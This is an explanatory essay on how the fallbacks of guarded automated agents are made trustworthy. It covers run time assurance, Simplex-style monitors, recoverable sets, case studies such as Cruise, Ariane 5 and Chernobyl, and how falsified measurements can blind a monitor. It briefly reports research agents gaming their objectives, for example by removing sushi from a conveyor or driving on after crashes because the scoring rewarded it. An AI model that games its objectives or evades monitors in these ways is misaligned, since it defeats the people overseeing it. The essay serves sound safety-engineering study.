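# Trusting the fallback: how the safety actions of a guarded AI agent are themselves made safe

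## What is a fallback, and why does it need to be trusted?

A guarded agent is an automated system whose proposed actions pass through a monitor before they take effect. The monitor checks whether the agent may continue acting. If the check fails, a switch transfers control from the agent to a fallback, an action or policy the designers prepared in advance, such as stopping, braking, undoing the last step, or calling a person.

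Engineers have built such arrangements for cars, aircraft, spacecraft and walking robots, under different names. Control engineers call them "safety filters". *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention scheme (the switch). Aerospace engineers use the term "run time assurance", and builders of AI systems often say "guardrails". In every version, the fallback is itself an action the system takes, and it can go wrong.

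### A car that loses its sight

Suppose a self-driving car is on a motorway when heavy rain begins. The agent is the driving software, which builds a picture of the road from camera images and uses it to choose the steering and speed. Software of this kind can fail suddenly. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing with a neural network that estimated the aircraft's position on the runway. The network had been trained on images from clear mornings. When rain began twenty seconds into the simulation, the estimates immediately went wrong, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

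The car's monitor therefore looks for signs that the cameras have become unreliable, such as images that no longer resemble the training data. When the warning signal passes a threshold, the switch disconnects the driving software. Something still has to drive the car. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that simply disabling a car's controller at speed is unsafe. The designers could have the car brake to a halt in its lane, but the lorry behind may hit it. They could have it pull onto the hard shoulder, but it would need the unreliable cameras to find the shoulder. They could hand control to the passenger, who may be asleep.

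### The regress

Written out in steps, the difficulty looks like this:

1. Nobody can show that every action of the agent is safe, so nobody should let it act unguarded.
2. A guard protects people by putting another action in place of the agent's. Stopping and waiting count as actions here.
3. The substitute can also cause harm.
4. So the fallback needs grounds for trust, as the agent did.
5. If a second guard is to supply those grounds, it too works by substituting an action, and that action can also cause harm.

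People must therefore trust at least one component in the chain for some reason other than the presence of another guard.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) considers automatic emergency braking as a guard for a self-driving car. The braking system needs only a simple sensor, such as radar, and some control laws derived from vehicle dynamics, so engineers can assure it strongly within a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it may brake unnecessarily or too hard, and it may cause a rear-end collision.

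Bloomfield and Rushby propose adding a safety system between the driving software and the emergency brake. Suppose the driving software classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an unclassified obstruction at the last moment and stop the car hard. The middle system could change lanes earlier as a precaution. But it relies on machine learning, so engineers cannot assure it as they can the brake. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require it only to reduce how often the car needs the emergency brake, and the safety claim still depends on the brake.

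They also consider fitting several emergency braking systems for different kinds of traffic, with a selector to inhibit those that do not apply. The selector will probably need machine learning too, but it cannot be held to the lighter demand, because inhibiting the wrong system removes protection. They rely instead on the selector's task being simple.

A single guard can also need a fallback. At each control cycle, many safety filters solve an optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed, rather than switching outright. Sometimes the solver returns no answer, or returns one too late. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the things a safety filter needs.

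### Safe, recoverable, trusted

Whether a fallback is safe depends heavily on when it starts. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is still in the *safe set*, the states in which no harm is occurring. But no brake can save it. It has left the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can keep the system inside the safe set from then on. (The vocabulary is a trap: Hobbs and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, use "constraint set" for the larger of these and "safe set" for the smaller.)

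A recoverable set depends on the fallback and on the conditions. A car that can only brake in a straight line will generally have a smaller set than one that can also steer round the obstacle. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car that can slow by 8 metres per second every second stops in about 56 metres. On a wet road that allows half that deceleration, it needs twice the distance, so many states that were recoverable in the dry no longer are. Half a second spent on sensing and switching adds another 15 metres. For safe switching, *Physical AI* therefore requires not only a good fallback manoeuvre but also a justified recoverable region, enough lead time, and rules for returning control to the agent without losing safety or switching back and forth repeatedly.

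Where a fallback is used can matter as much as when. Sinha and colleagues describe a delivery drone whose fallback is to land, which is fine over a field but adds a hazard over trees or a road. They criticise earlier designs for assuming that some safe fallback is always available, or that handing over to a human is always safe. In their own design, the drone adjusts its normal flight only as much as needed to keep a safe landing within reach.

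The *trusted base* is the set of parts that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. For the emergency brake, it includes the radar, the control laws, the switch and the brakes, along with an assumption about how well the tyres grip. The appeal of this arrangement is that the trusted base does not include the driving software.

It is easy to overlook components that belong in the trusted base. Bloomfield and Rushby describe another guard that simulates each proposed manoeuvre against the car's internal model of its surroundings and rejects the unsafe ones. Engineers can write this guard by traditional methods and check it thoroughly, but it still depends on the model, which a learned perception system builds. If perception misses a pedestrian, both the agent and the guard miss her. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables the main system and its backup together.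 Sinha and colleagues try to avoid it by letting the fallback use only measurements that stay accurate when the cameras fail, such as those from motion sensors, but the trusted base must then include those sensors.

### Which step each answer denies

A designer who proves the agent safe before deployment rejects the first step of the argument, that nobody can show the agent's actions to be safe. Dalrymple and colleagues aim for roughly this, though they still want a backup in case the model behind the proof is wrong. A designer who instead proves the fallback safe accepts that the agent is untrustworthy but denies that the fallback can cause harm, at least from the states and under the conditions that the proof covers.

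A fallback that would fail in many situations does not need to be trusted in general if a monitor checks at run time whether it would work. The monitor lets the agent's action through only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards, and otherwise runs the fallback immediately. If the system starts in the recoverable set, meaning the states from which the fallback works, every permitted action keeps it there, so the fallback never has to start from a state in which it would fail. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) states a theorem of this kind and adds that the result holds for any fallback, as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether that fallback will succeed. With a poor fallback, the guarantee still holds but covers few states, perhaps none, because the recoverable set is smaller. The monitor now has to be trusted, which raises the same questions about the monitor as about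 the fallback.

Designers who limit the fallback to reversible actions assume that it cannot do lasting harm. A pre-approved action may have downsides, but someone with the authority to accept them has done so in advance. Designers who hand control to a person assume that a human fallback does not need the same kind of evidence of safety as a machine.

Those who train a fallback base their trust on its record against the failures it was trained to handle, and reject the idea that trust must come from a further guard. Testing can be combined with any of these answers. Those who rely on testing alone accept every step of the argument, but settle for a tolerable failure rate instead of an assurance that the fallback never harms anyone.

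### Why guarding can still be a gain

A fallback needs trust just as the agent does, but it is still worth having because it is easier to examine. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up. The system could not have flown the training sortie, but because it had to recognise only one danger and carry out one manoeuvre, engineers can examine it much more thoroughly than everything a pilot does.

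Hobbs and colleagues argue that a guard is usually simpler to verify than the agent because it does not have to meet any of the agent's performance goals. Verifying the guard does not get harder as the agent grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work when they change the agent. For learned systems, which developers retrain often, avoiding this repetition may well save the most work.

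In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use the same reasoning to recommend aiming for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI", and treating the learned parts as untrusted black boxes under external checks. They concede that the guard may also need AI, since perception is difficult without it. External checks help less in that case, and they ask that AI-based checkers be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor.

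The word "guardrail" tends to obscure these conditions, because a roadside barrier doesn't need the sensors and predictions about when to act that a fallback depends on. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) asked whether the usual talk of AI guardrails is too simple, and looked to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. Being specific means at least stating what the guard is supposed to do and under what assumptions it can do it.

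A small experiment shows how much those assumptions matter. A guard is "only as good as the assumptions behind it", write Borquez and Fisac (2026) in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*. They took a simulated racing car whose driving policy had learned on tracks with gentle left-hand corners and ran it on tracks with sharp corners, including right turns. Without a guard it crashed in 45 of 60 laps. Their guard could brake to a stop with the wheels straight, hard left or hard right, and with it the car never crashed. Then they cut the tyre grip by over 40 per cent without changing the guard's model of the car:

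| Guard | Crashes in 60 laps, grip as assumed | Crashes in 60 laps, grip reduced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 |
| Permissive (steps in late) | 0 | 10 |
| Cautious (steps in early) | 0 | 0 |

So a guard with a false assumption still did far better than no guard. Extra caution made up for the error, but added about one second per lap when the grip was normal. Borquez and Fisac call these results preliminary. The guard measured only the car's clearance from the edge of the track, so a sudden stop counted as harmless, which it would not be on a motorway.

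A guarded agent still needs to be reliable. Hobbs and colleagues present run time assurance as a way to add confidence in an agent, not as a substitute for having some to begin with. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 hours and its guard fails on one in 1,000 of those occasions. Harm then occurs about once in a million hours. If the agent errs every hour instead, harm occurs about once in 1,000 hours with the same guard. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the two failures are independent, a condition that Dalrymple and colleagues attach to the same calculation for redundant components. The failures are not independent if, for example, rain can blind the agent and the guard at the same time.

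### Where the chain might stop

The chain could end with a component simple enough to check completely. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a program that checks mathematical proofs. Finding a proof that an algorithm meets its specification may take a long and opaque search, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof. People then need to understand the checker, but not the search or even the proof.

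The chain might also stop at a proof that the system renews at every step. Sinha and colleagues' controller replans continually, and each plan must include a complete fallback that reaches a "recovery set" within a fixed number of steps. A recovery set is a group of states in which some simple policy keeps the system safe without the failed sensors. For the drone, sitting motionless on the ground is one such set. The fallback only has to work from where the drone is now.

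Or it might stop at someone whom people accept for reasons other than proof of safety, such as a driver, an operator or an official who signs the approval. People are allowed to drive without proof that they are safe, on the basis of a licence, some training and legal responsibility.

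## When has the fallback itself caused the harm?

### Doing nothing

Many guards fall back on doing nothing, such as switching off the machine, refusing the request or leaving the car where it is. This fallback is not exempt from the regress, because doing nothing also determines what happens next without the system, and that can be harmful. A patient, for example, still needs the drug after an infusion pump shuts down.

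AI researchers met this problem while trying to keep agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how heavily that counts. The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the agent's starting state, the agent gains by preventing changes that have nothing to do with it. In one of the small test worlds, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. They define doing nothing as having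 the same effect as being switched off for that step.

This works for vases and sushi but not for a car on a winding road. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, points out that a self-driving car entering a bend will crash if it does nothing. The baseline is then a wreck. Suppose one turn of the wheel decides whether the car stays on the road. Driving off the road carries no penalty, because it produces the state the baseline assumes, while steering round the bend may carry a large one. Krakovna and colleagues recommend two measures of d. One counts only lost options, so steering carries no penalty. The other counts changes in either direction, so it penalises steering because that keeps the car working.

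*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) separates tasks where inaction is safe, such as cleaning, from tasks that need continuous control, where inaction can be disastrous. Setting the baseline at the moment of deployment does not help if the agent took over a moving car from a human driver. The paper suggests using a policy that experts know to be safe, but says that designing one takes time and is not always feasible. A guard's fallback also has to be a policy known to be safe, and making inaction the default does not remove the need to establish that.

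Stopping is safe when the system can come to rest, and stay at rest, without causing harm. The second condition requires the resting state to belong to a set of states that the system never leaves while it does nothing (an invariant set for that policy), and every state in that set must be safe. A cleaning robot usually meets both conditions, as does a car in a parking bay. An aeroplane in flight fails the first because it cannot come to rest in the air. A car stopped in a live lane fails the second, and one that halts at a junction can block everyone else, as Waymo's robotaxis did during a San Francisco power cut in 2025.

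### The pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors (GM), stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then drove on. A human-driven car had hit her in the next lane and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), according to the technical analysis summarised by Smart Cities Dive. It had slowed only slightly, a fraction of a second earlier, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped, Carrier Management (2024) reported. It then began to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to take it out of traffic, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), seriously injuring her.

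Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the root cause. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before that vehicle hit her. The decisive error came after the robotaxi itself hit her. According to the IoT M2M Council's summary of the findings, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the software classified the collision as a side impact and so selected the wrong fallback, pulling over instead of making an emergency stop.

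The car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, as Fox Business reported in *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. From that lane, pulling over could achieve little. Most of the woman's body was out of view of the lidar, the car's laser sensor. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera from the impact to the final stop, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked her. Exponent found no fault with the sensors.

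Clearing the lane is reasonable after a light sideswipe, and Cruise had reason to want it because people had complained about stranded cars almost since the service began in 2022. But pulling over is itself driving, and it requires correct information about where the car is, where the kerb is and what is in the way. Here it began just after an impact that the software had misclassified. The trusted base for the emergency stop therefore included the collision classifier, much as Bloomfield and Rushby's set of emergency brakes depends on a selector. A driver who waits and looks does not need to classify the collision correctly. According to the report quoted by IoT World Today, an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

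Cruise commissioned the investigation behind these findings. It produced a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, largely about who knew and said what, and a redacted 86-page technical analysis by Exponent (Koopman, 2024). Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. This is a reason to be cautious about the account of the companies' conduct, but less of a reason to doubt the technical findings, since Cruise had little to gain from a conclusion that its own software chose the wrong manoeuvre.

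Driving software that learns from examples may have no response to a collision. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a model whose training data contained only successful drives. In the CARLA simulator, the model often kept accelerating after a crash and hit something else. The scoring sometimes rewarded this, because a car that kept driving could resume its route, while one that stopped risked a "vehicle blocked" infraction, which can end the route.

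### A backup with the same fault

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, because its equipment had responded to an error as specified. The rocket measured its attitude and movement with two inertial reference units, each with its own computer. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a standby with identical hardware and software.

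The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a failed number conversion in that software. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion could fail this way. They left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and partly because they reasoned that the values would stay within limits. They were wrong about one of the three, the horizontal bias, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the reasoning.

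The flight did not need the calculation, which belonged to a routine that aligned the units before lift-off. On earlier Ariane models, the routine kept running for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode so that the crew would not have to repeat an alignment of 45 minutes or more after a brief hold in the countdown. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the routine to keep running, but its engineers kept it the same as on Ariane 4.

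The specification required the units to respond to any software exception by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting down the processor. A unit could not restart in flight, because recalculating the rocket's attitude was too difficult. The standby shut down first and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, according to BTW Media, so no working unit was left to switch to. The engine nozzles swung to their extreme positions and the rocket veered off course.

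Shutting down a unit makes sense if a random hardware fault caused the error, because the other unit is probably healthy. The Board found that the Ariane programme had designed its error handling only for such faults. But a design error in software is present in every copy, so the same input can trigger it in all of them. In the Board's words, the response switched off "two still healthy critical units".

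The supplier had tested the units rigorously for environmental conditions, but nobody had tested them with Ariane 5's countdown, flight sequence and trajectory. Simulations of complete flights used software models instead of the real units, following a decision in 1992. The Board concluded that a ground test using a turntable and simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the problem.

The Board recommended that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best estimate, and the European Space Agency (ESA) announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that the units would no longer shut down their processors when they detected a fault. This change would probably have saved the flight, because the error lay in a routine that the flight did not need. However, a unit with a broken gyroscope could keep sending plausible but wrong data, and it would be better to shut that unit down. Choosing between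 shutting a unit down and keeping it running requires a monitor that can tell the faults apart.

Another fallback on the same flight worked. The rocket's self-destruct system fired when the electrical links between the boosters and the core stage broke, and the debris fell on swamp and savanna. The system did not depend on the inertial units because a physical break triggered it.

### A shutdown that first added power

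At Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which probably increased the reactor's power at first. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains how this could happen. A reactor's power rises or falls with its *reactivity*, roughly the tendency of the chain reaction to grow. Operators lower the reactivity by inserting rods that absorb neutrons. In this type of reactor, most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber to keep water out of the space the absorber left when withdrawn.

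When a control rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre-high core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. On a shutdown signal, the rod moved down and the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity there rose, though the shutdown was meant to reduce it. Nuclear engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram, and they call this defect the "positive scram" effect.

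The rods moved at about 0.4 metres per second and needed 18 seconds to go in fully. The graphite took about three seconds to push out the lower column of water. The operators pressed the button at 01:23:40, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*. Power had been about 200 megawatts at the start of the test. By 01:23:43, it had passed 530 megawatts and was still climbing. Fuel channels then ruptured and displaced the structure above the core, jamming the rods halfway down.

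The same shutdown could work when the reactor was in other states. If the absorbers are already partly inserted, moving them in slightly further reduces reactivity at once. That night the operators had fully withdrawn almost all the rods, and the chain reactions in the upper and lower halves of the core were running almost independently. The reactivity added at the bottom could therefore take effect before the absorbers entering at the top had much influence there.

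Another shutdown trigger would not have helped. In 1986 the IAEA's advisory group said that an automatic trip, which the operators had blocked, would have saved the reactor. By 1992 it no longer thought so. The trip would have inserted the same rods and might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier.

Engineers had known about the defect since 1983, when start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed it. A Soviet commission, whose findings the IAEA reprinted, says tests at Chernobyl's own Unit 4 revealed it too. Specialists proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many the operators could fully withdraw, but nobody implemented the proposals before the accident. Apparently many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

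Hobbs and colleagues argue that guards can be simple because they need not meet the agent's performance goals. That argument did not apply here, because the rods that shut the reactor down were part of the system that controlled its power and evened it out across the core. The commission also found that the designers had judged the emergency system by how well the plant would serve the electricity grid, rather than by nuclear safety. After the accident, engineers installed a fast emergency system that could fully insert its rods in 2.5 seconds.

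How much the shutdown contributed remains uncertain. The IAEA's group calls it "probably a decisive contributory factor" but adds that nobody may ever know for certain. Nuclear Engineering International describes a competing explanation, in which the slowing coolant pumps let water begin to boil at the bottom of the core, and the steam drove the power up. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed this in the same magazine, arguing that the automatic regulator had coped with a 10 per cent fall in coolant flow and that the power had not risen. If he was right, the shutdown is the likelier trigger. Dyatlov had a personal stake, since the first Soviet account had blamed the operators, but the IAEA's group also shifted much of the emphasis from the operators to the design. The shutdown was certainly dangerous and probably helped to destroy the reactor.

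### Error handlers

Famous accidents show that a fallback can cause harm, but not how often faulty fallbacks cause serious failures. Those cases can be counted in software, where a program's fallback is its error handler. This is the code that runs when one part of the program reports that it could not do its job. It tries again, gives up, or switches to something else.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis, five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. They sampled at random from serious failures that users had reported since 2010, leaving out duplicates. Two people separately examined the logs, source code and fix for each failure, then agreed on a diagnosis. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures.

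Of the 198, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access or data. Faulty handling of an error caused 92 per cent of these, compared with 25 per cent of the other failures. In almost every case the original error was not fatal and the program had noticed it. The mistakes in the handlers were often simple:

| What went wrong | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
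| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler shut down the whole system for an error that did not require it | 8% |
| The handler was unfinished, with a "TODO" or similar note in it | 2% |
| The handler had another fault that running it once would have exposed | 23% |
| The handler had a more complex fault | 34% |
| The failure did not come from faulty error handling | 8% |

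In the largest group of simple mistakes, the error handler does nothing about the error. In one case, HBase was splitting a large table in two and had already removed the record of the old table when an error interrupted it. The handler only logged the error and carried on, so the system had neither the old table nor the new ones, and users lost data. Other handlers did just as much harm by doing too much. A brief fault in HDFS's central server made every storage machine shut itself down, because the programmers had written one handler for all errors, although only one of those errors justified a shutdown.

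More complex faults arose when a reasonable response was used in a situation its designers had not expected. When a user's computer reported a damaged copy of some data, HDFS marked that copy as bad. Then a computer with faulty memory began reporting damage in almost everything it read. HDFS accepted the reports without checking the copies and marked healthy data as lost for everyone.

The percentages imply that about half of the sampled failures with faulty error handling were catastrophic, against roughly 3 per cent of the rest. But neither figure shows how often error handlers fail, because, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, an error that is handled properly never becomes a reported failure. The 92 per cent is also high partly because the systems are built to survive the failure of individual parts, so a general outage usually requires recovery to fail as well. Yuan and colleagues cite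 an earlier study of IBM's MVS operating system that found the same pattern in a much weaker form, with faulty error recovery causing 21 per cent of all failures and 36 per cent of those with a high impact.

Yuan and colleagues also wrote a program to look for the three simplest mistakes, the first three in the table. It found 121 new bugs and 379 questionable handlers in nine systems, and raised 115 false alarms. One handler in HBase was empty except for the comment "Will never happen". But the error could occur if a number grew too large, and the developers later fixed the handler.

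### Four ways a fallback fails

These failures fall into four types, and a single accident can belong to more than one:

| Type | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action for the state | The fallback can work from some states, but not from the one in which it starts | Cruise's pull-over; the rods at Chernobyl; inaction in a bend |
| Shared fault | The main system and the fallback suffer a common-cause failure | Ariane's two inertial units |
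| Untested path | Nobody has run the fallback under the conditions that call for it | Ariane's response to an exception; many of the error handlers |
| Action taken too late | The fallback would have worked if it had started sooner or acted faster | Rod insertion at Chernobyl, apart from the graphite defect |

A remedy for one type of failure can be useless against another. On Ariane, a third inertial unit with the same software would have shut down like the other two, and multiplying the units' failure rates would have given a reassuring but meaningless number. Better testing would probably have prevented the Ariane failure, but at Chernobyl tests had already found the defect and nobody acted on the result.

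Lateness is the easiest type to confuse with the others. The San Francisco investigation found that the car could not have predicted the accident, even though the first impact looks like a case of braking too late. At Chernobyl the shutdown system was too slow. The Soviet commission concluded that under some conditions, by the time the power reached the level that triggers a shutdown, the rods could no longer stop the reaction without serious damage to the fuel. Yet pressing the button half a minute sooner might not have helped that night, because the rods were already fully withdrawn and would still have pushed the graphite into the water.

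## Can a fallback be proved safe before it is used?

Engineers can prove some fallbacks safe in advance, and such a proof can hold whatever the agent does. But it covers only certain starting states, and it assumes particular physical conditions and a maximum delay in switching to the fallback. For example, a correct proof that the shutdown rods at Chernobyl were safe would have had to exclude the reactor's state when the operators pressed the shutdown button.

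### The Simplex architecture

Much of the work on fallbacks that are proved safe goes back to computer scientist Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In his Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system day to day, and a simple, verified one takes over when the complex one is about to cause trouble. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the aim as keeping the safety of the simple algorithm while gaining the features of the complex one.

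Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose you have a fast, complicated sorting program you don't trust and a slow, simple one you have proved correct. You run the fast program and check whether its output is in order. If it isn't, you run the slow one on the original list. The final list is always correct, even if the fast program has bugs.

This works because the original list is still there after a failed attempt, whereas a car that has hit a wall cannot go back and try the other controller. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives the example of a rule that a car must stay at least one foot from other cars. A monitor that checks only this rule would trigger too late, so it has to check something stricter, such as whether the gap exceeds the stopping distance at the current speed.

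For a physical machine, designers identify the safe set, work out the smaller recoverable set inside it, and switch to the fallback at the edge of the recoverable set, as Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certified Control*. They cite the Boeing 777, which has a complex, highly optimised main controller. A second controller, based on the control laws of the 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that older and simpler design.

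The second controller should be simple as well as different from the first. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo writes that dividing a fixed development effort among several versions of a program can raise or lower the system's reliability. A simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions matters more.

Engineers then have to prove that the fallback, starting anywhere in the recoverable set, keeps the system inside the safe set from then on. They also have to prove that the monitor switches to the fallback whenever the agent's next action could take the system out of the recoverable set. The agent must not be able to block or overrule this switch. Jackson and colleagues note that designers often isolate the guard from the rest of the system for this reason.

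The guard also has to be fast enough. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), a paper about telecommunication networks, gives the constraint as:

time to decide + time to check + time to enforce ≤ time allowed for one control cycle

The checker has only the time left after the other two, so a fast control loop may allow only a few simple checks.

Engineers can leave the agent's software out of the proof, but they need to know how much the agent can change the system between checks. That limit must come from something other than the agent's good behaviour, such as a motor's maximum force, and whatever enforces it is part of the trusted base.

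### A worked example

Take a machine whose state is a single number x, its distance from where it should be. If nothing corrects it, x grows by 20 per cent at every step, much as a balancing robot tilts further once it starts to fall. A controller can add a correction u:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)

The machine is safe as long as x is between −10 and 10. The fallback can apply a correction of at most 1 in either direction.

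At x = 4, the growth adds 0.8 and the fallback can subtract 1, so the next state is 3.8. After that comes 3.56, and x eventually returns to zero. At x = 5, the growth and the correction cancel. At x = 6, the growth is 1.2, so the fallback can only hold the next state to 6.2. x keeps rising and reaches 10.16 nine steps after starting at 6.

The machine is still in the safe set during the first eight of those steps, but the fallback could not have brought it back even from the start, because it can do so only when x is below 5, which is half of the safe range. With the fallback at full strength, the gap between x and 5 is multiplied by 1.2 at each step, so x moves further above 5 if it starts above 5, and towards zero if it starts below.

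If we now add an agent whose correction can be at most 0.5, then at worst it pushes the wrong way and the next state is 1.2x + 0.5. This must not exceed 5, so the agent may act only while x is at most (5 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 3.75. The monitor must therefore trigger at about 3.75, although the machine does no harm until x passes 10.

The safety proof is short. If x is between 0 and 3.75, the agent acts and the next state is at most 5. If x is between 3.75 and 5, the fallback acts and x does not increase. The same argument works for negative values. So if x starts between −5 and 5, it stays there, which makes this range an invariant set. The proof holds whether the agent is a well-tested program, an untested neural network or a system deliberately trying to cause harm, as long as it cannot apply more than 0.5.

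Delay shrinks the agent's range quickly. Suppose the agent stays in control for some extra steps after the monitor triggers:

| Extra steps before the fallback acts | Highest safe trigger (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 2.71 |
| 2 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.01 |
| 6 | None |

With a delay of six steps, the fallback itself works as well as before, but no trigger is safe because the agent could push the machine from zero to beyond 5 before the fallback starts.

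Real machines have many variables, and the shape of the recoverable set can be too complicated for engineers to work out in advance. They may instead have the system check at each step whether the fallback would still work.

### When someone tampers with the measurements

The monitor in the example measures x exactly. If its reading could be wrong by 0.5, it would have to trigger at a reading of 3.25. This works only if the error has a limit, and it may not have one if an attacker controls some of the sensors.

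Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, studies this problem in mobile phone networks, where a learned controller might balance the load between cells using measurements that come partly from people's phones. The paper distinguishes the same three sets as the example: the safe set, the recoverable set and the "trigger set", in which the monitor does not intervene. Al-Eryani calls confusing the first two a common error.

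In the systems Al-Eryani studies, the recoverable set is smaller than the safe set exactly when the fallback is too weak to hold the system at the safety limit. In the worked example, holding x at 10 would take a correction of 0.2 × 10 = 2, but the fallback can supply at most 1. A fallback of strength 2 could hold the system anywhere in the safe set, so the two sets would be the same.

Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to be stronger than the agent, so that it can undo what the agent did. That is a sensible margin, but the worked example doesn't strictly need it. If the agent could also apply a correction of 1, a trigger just below 3.33 would still be safe, because the fallback would take over before x reached 5.

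The main result is, roughly, that the measurements must be redundant enough for the monitor to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on, even if an attacker has falsified some of them. If the attacker controls k measurement channels, the monitor must still be able to do this after losing any 2k channels. The number doubles because the false readings conflict with the true ones, and the monitor may be unable to distinguish which group is false.

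If this condition fails, an attacker can make a safe state and a dangerous one look identical. In a simulated network of six cells, Al-Eryani let an attacker control two measurement channels, one more than the network could withstand. A monitor that took the readings to mean the system was safe never triggered, and the system left the safe set at step 16. Another monitor checked every state that could explain the readings and triggered if any of them was too close to the limit. It handed over to the fallback at step 13, and the system never exceeded 58 per cent of the limit.

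A cautious monitor can keep the system safe, but an attacker can still choose when the fallback runs by pushing the system up to the trigger. If the fallback causes a little harm each time it runs, such as dropping phone calls, the attacker could use it to do that harm.

The best defence was to add measurements that phones cannot falsify. Three trusted counters inside the base stations raised the number of corrupted channels the model network could withstand from two to six. These results come from a simplified mathematical model, and the full guarantee requires measurements without random noise.

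### What a theorem about fallbacks guarantees

Mitsch and Platzer extend a method that links a proof made before deployment to a check made while the system runs. They model the machine, its controller and the relevant physics mathematically, and prove that every run of the model that starts in an acceptable state stays safe. The proof uses a property that is true at the start, remains true after every step and implies safety. In their example, the property is that x lies between −5 and 5.

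The model usually permits several actions in a given state. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, a pilot may fly straight on or enter a circling pattern, provided that, according to the model, the choice will avoid another aircraft. They define a fallback as any program that produces only actions the model permits, and they prove two theorems about it.

The first covers bad decisions by the agent. Suppose the safety property holds and the agent proposes an action that the model does not permit. If the fallback replaces this action before it takes effect, the property still holds after the machine's next movement. The original proof covers every permitted action, including the fallback, so the fallback doesn't need its own proof.

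The theorem is a direct answer to the regress, but it applies only when the fallback produces a permitted action. A fallback could satisfy the definition and still be useless in states where it finds no action. Designers must therefore show that a permitted action always exists and that the fallback will find one in time.

The second theorem covers cases where the world does not behave as the model predicts. The monitor checks whether the change between successive measurements is possible under the model. For instance, if the model implies that a quantity can only rise, a fall shows that the model is wrong. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback would preserve safety if it took over at the start of the deviation.

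That guarantee has two limits. The monitor detects the deviation from its physical effects, so some of the movement has already happened by then. The theorem also assumes that the machine follows the model again once the fallback is in control. That may be reasonable if a car's wheels slipped for a moment, but if the road has turned to ice, the fallback's braking will not match the model either.

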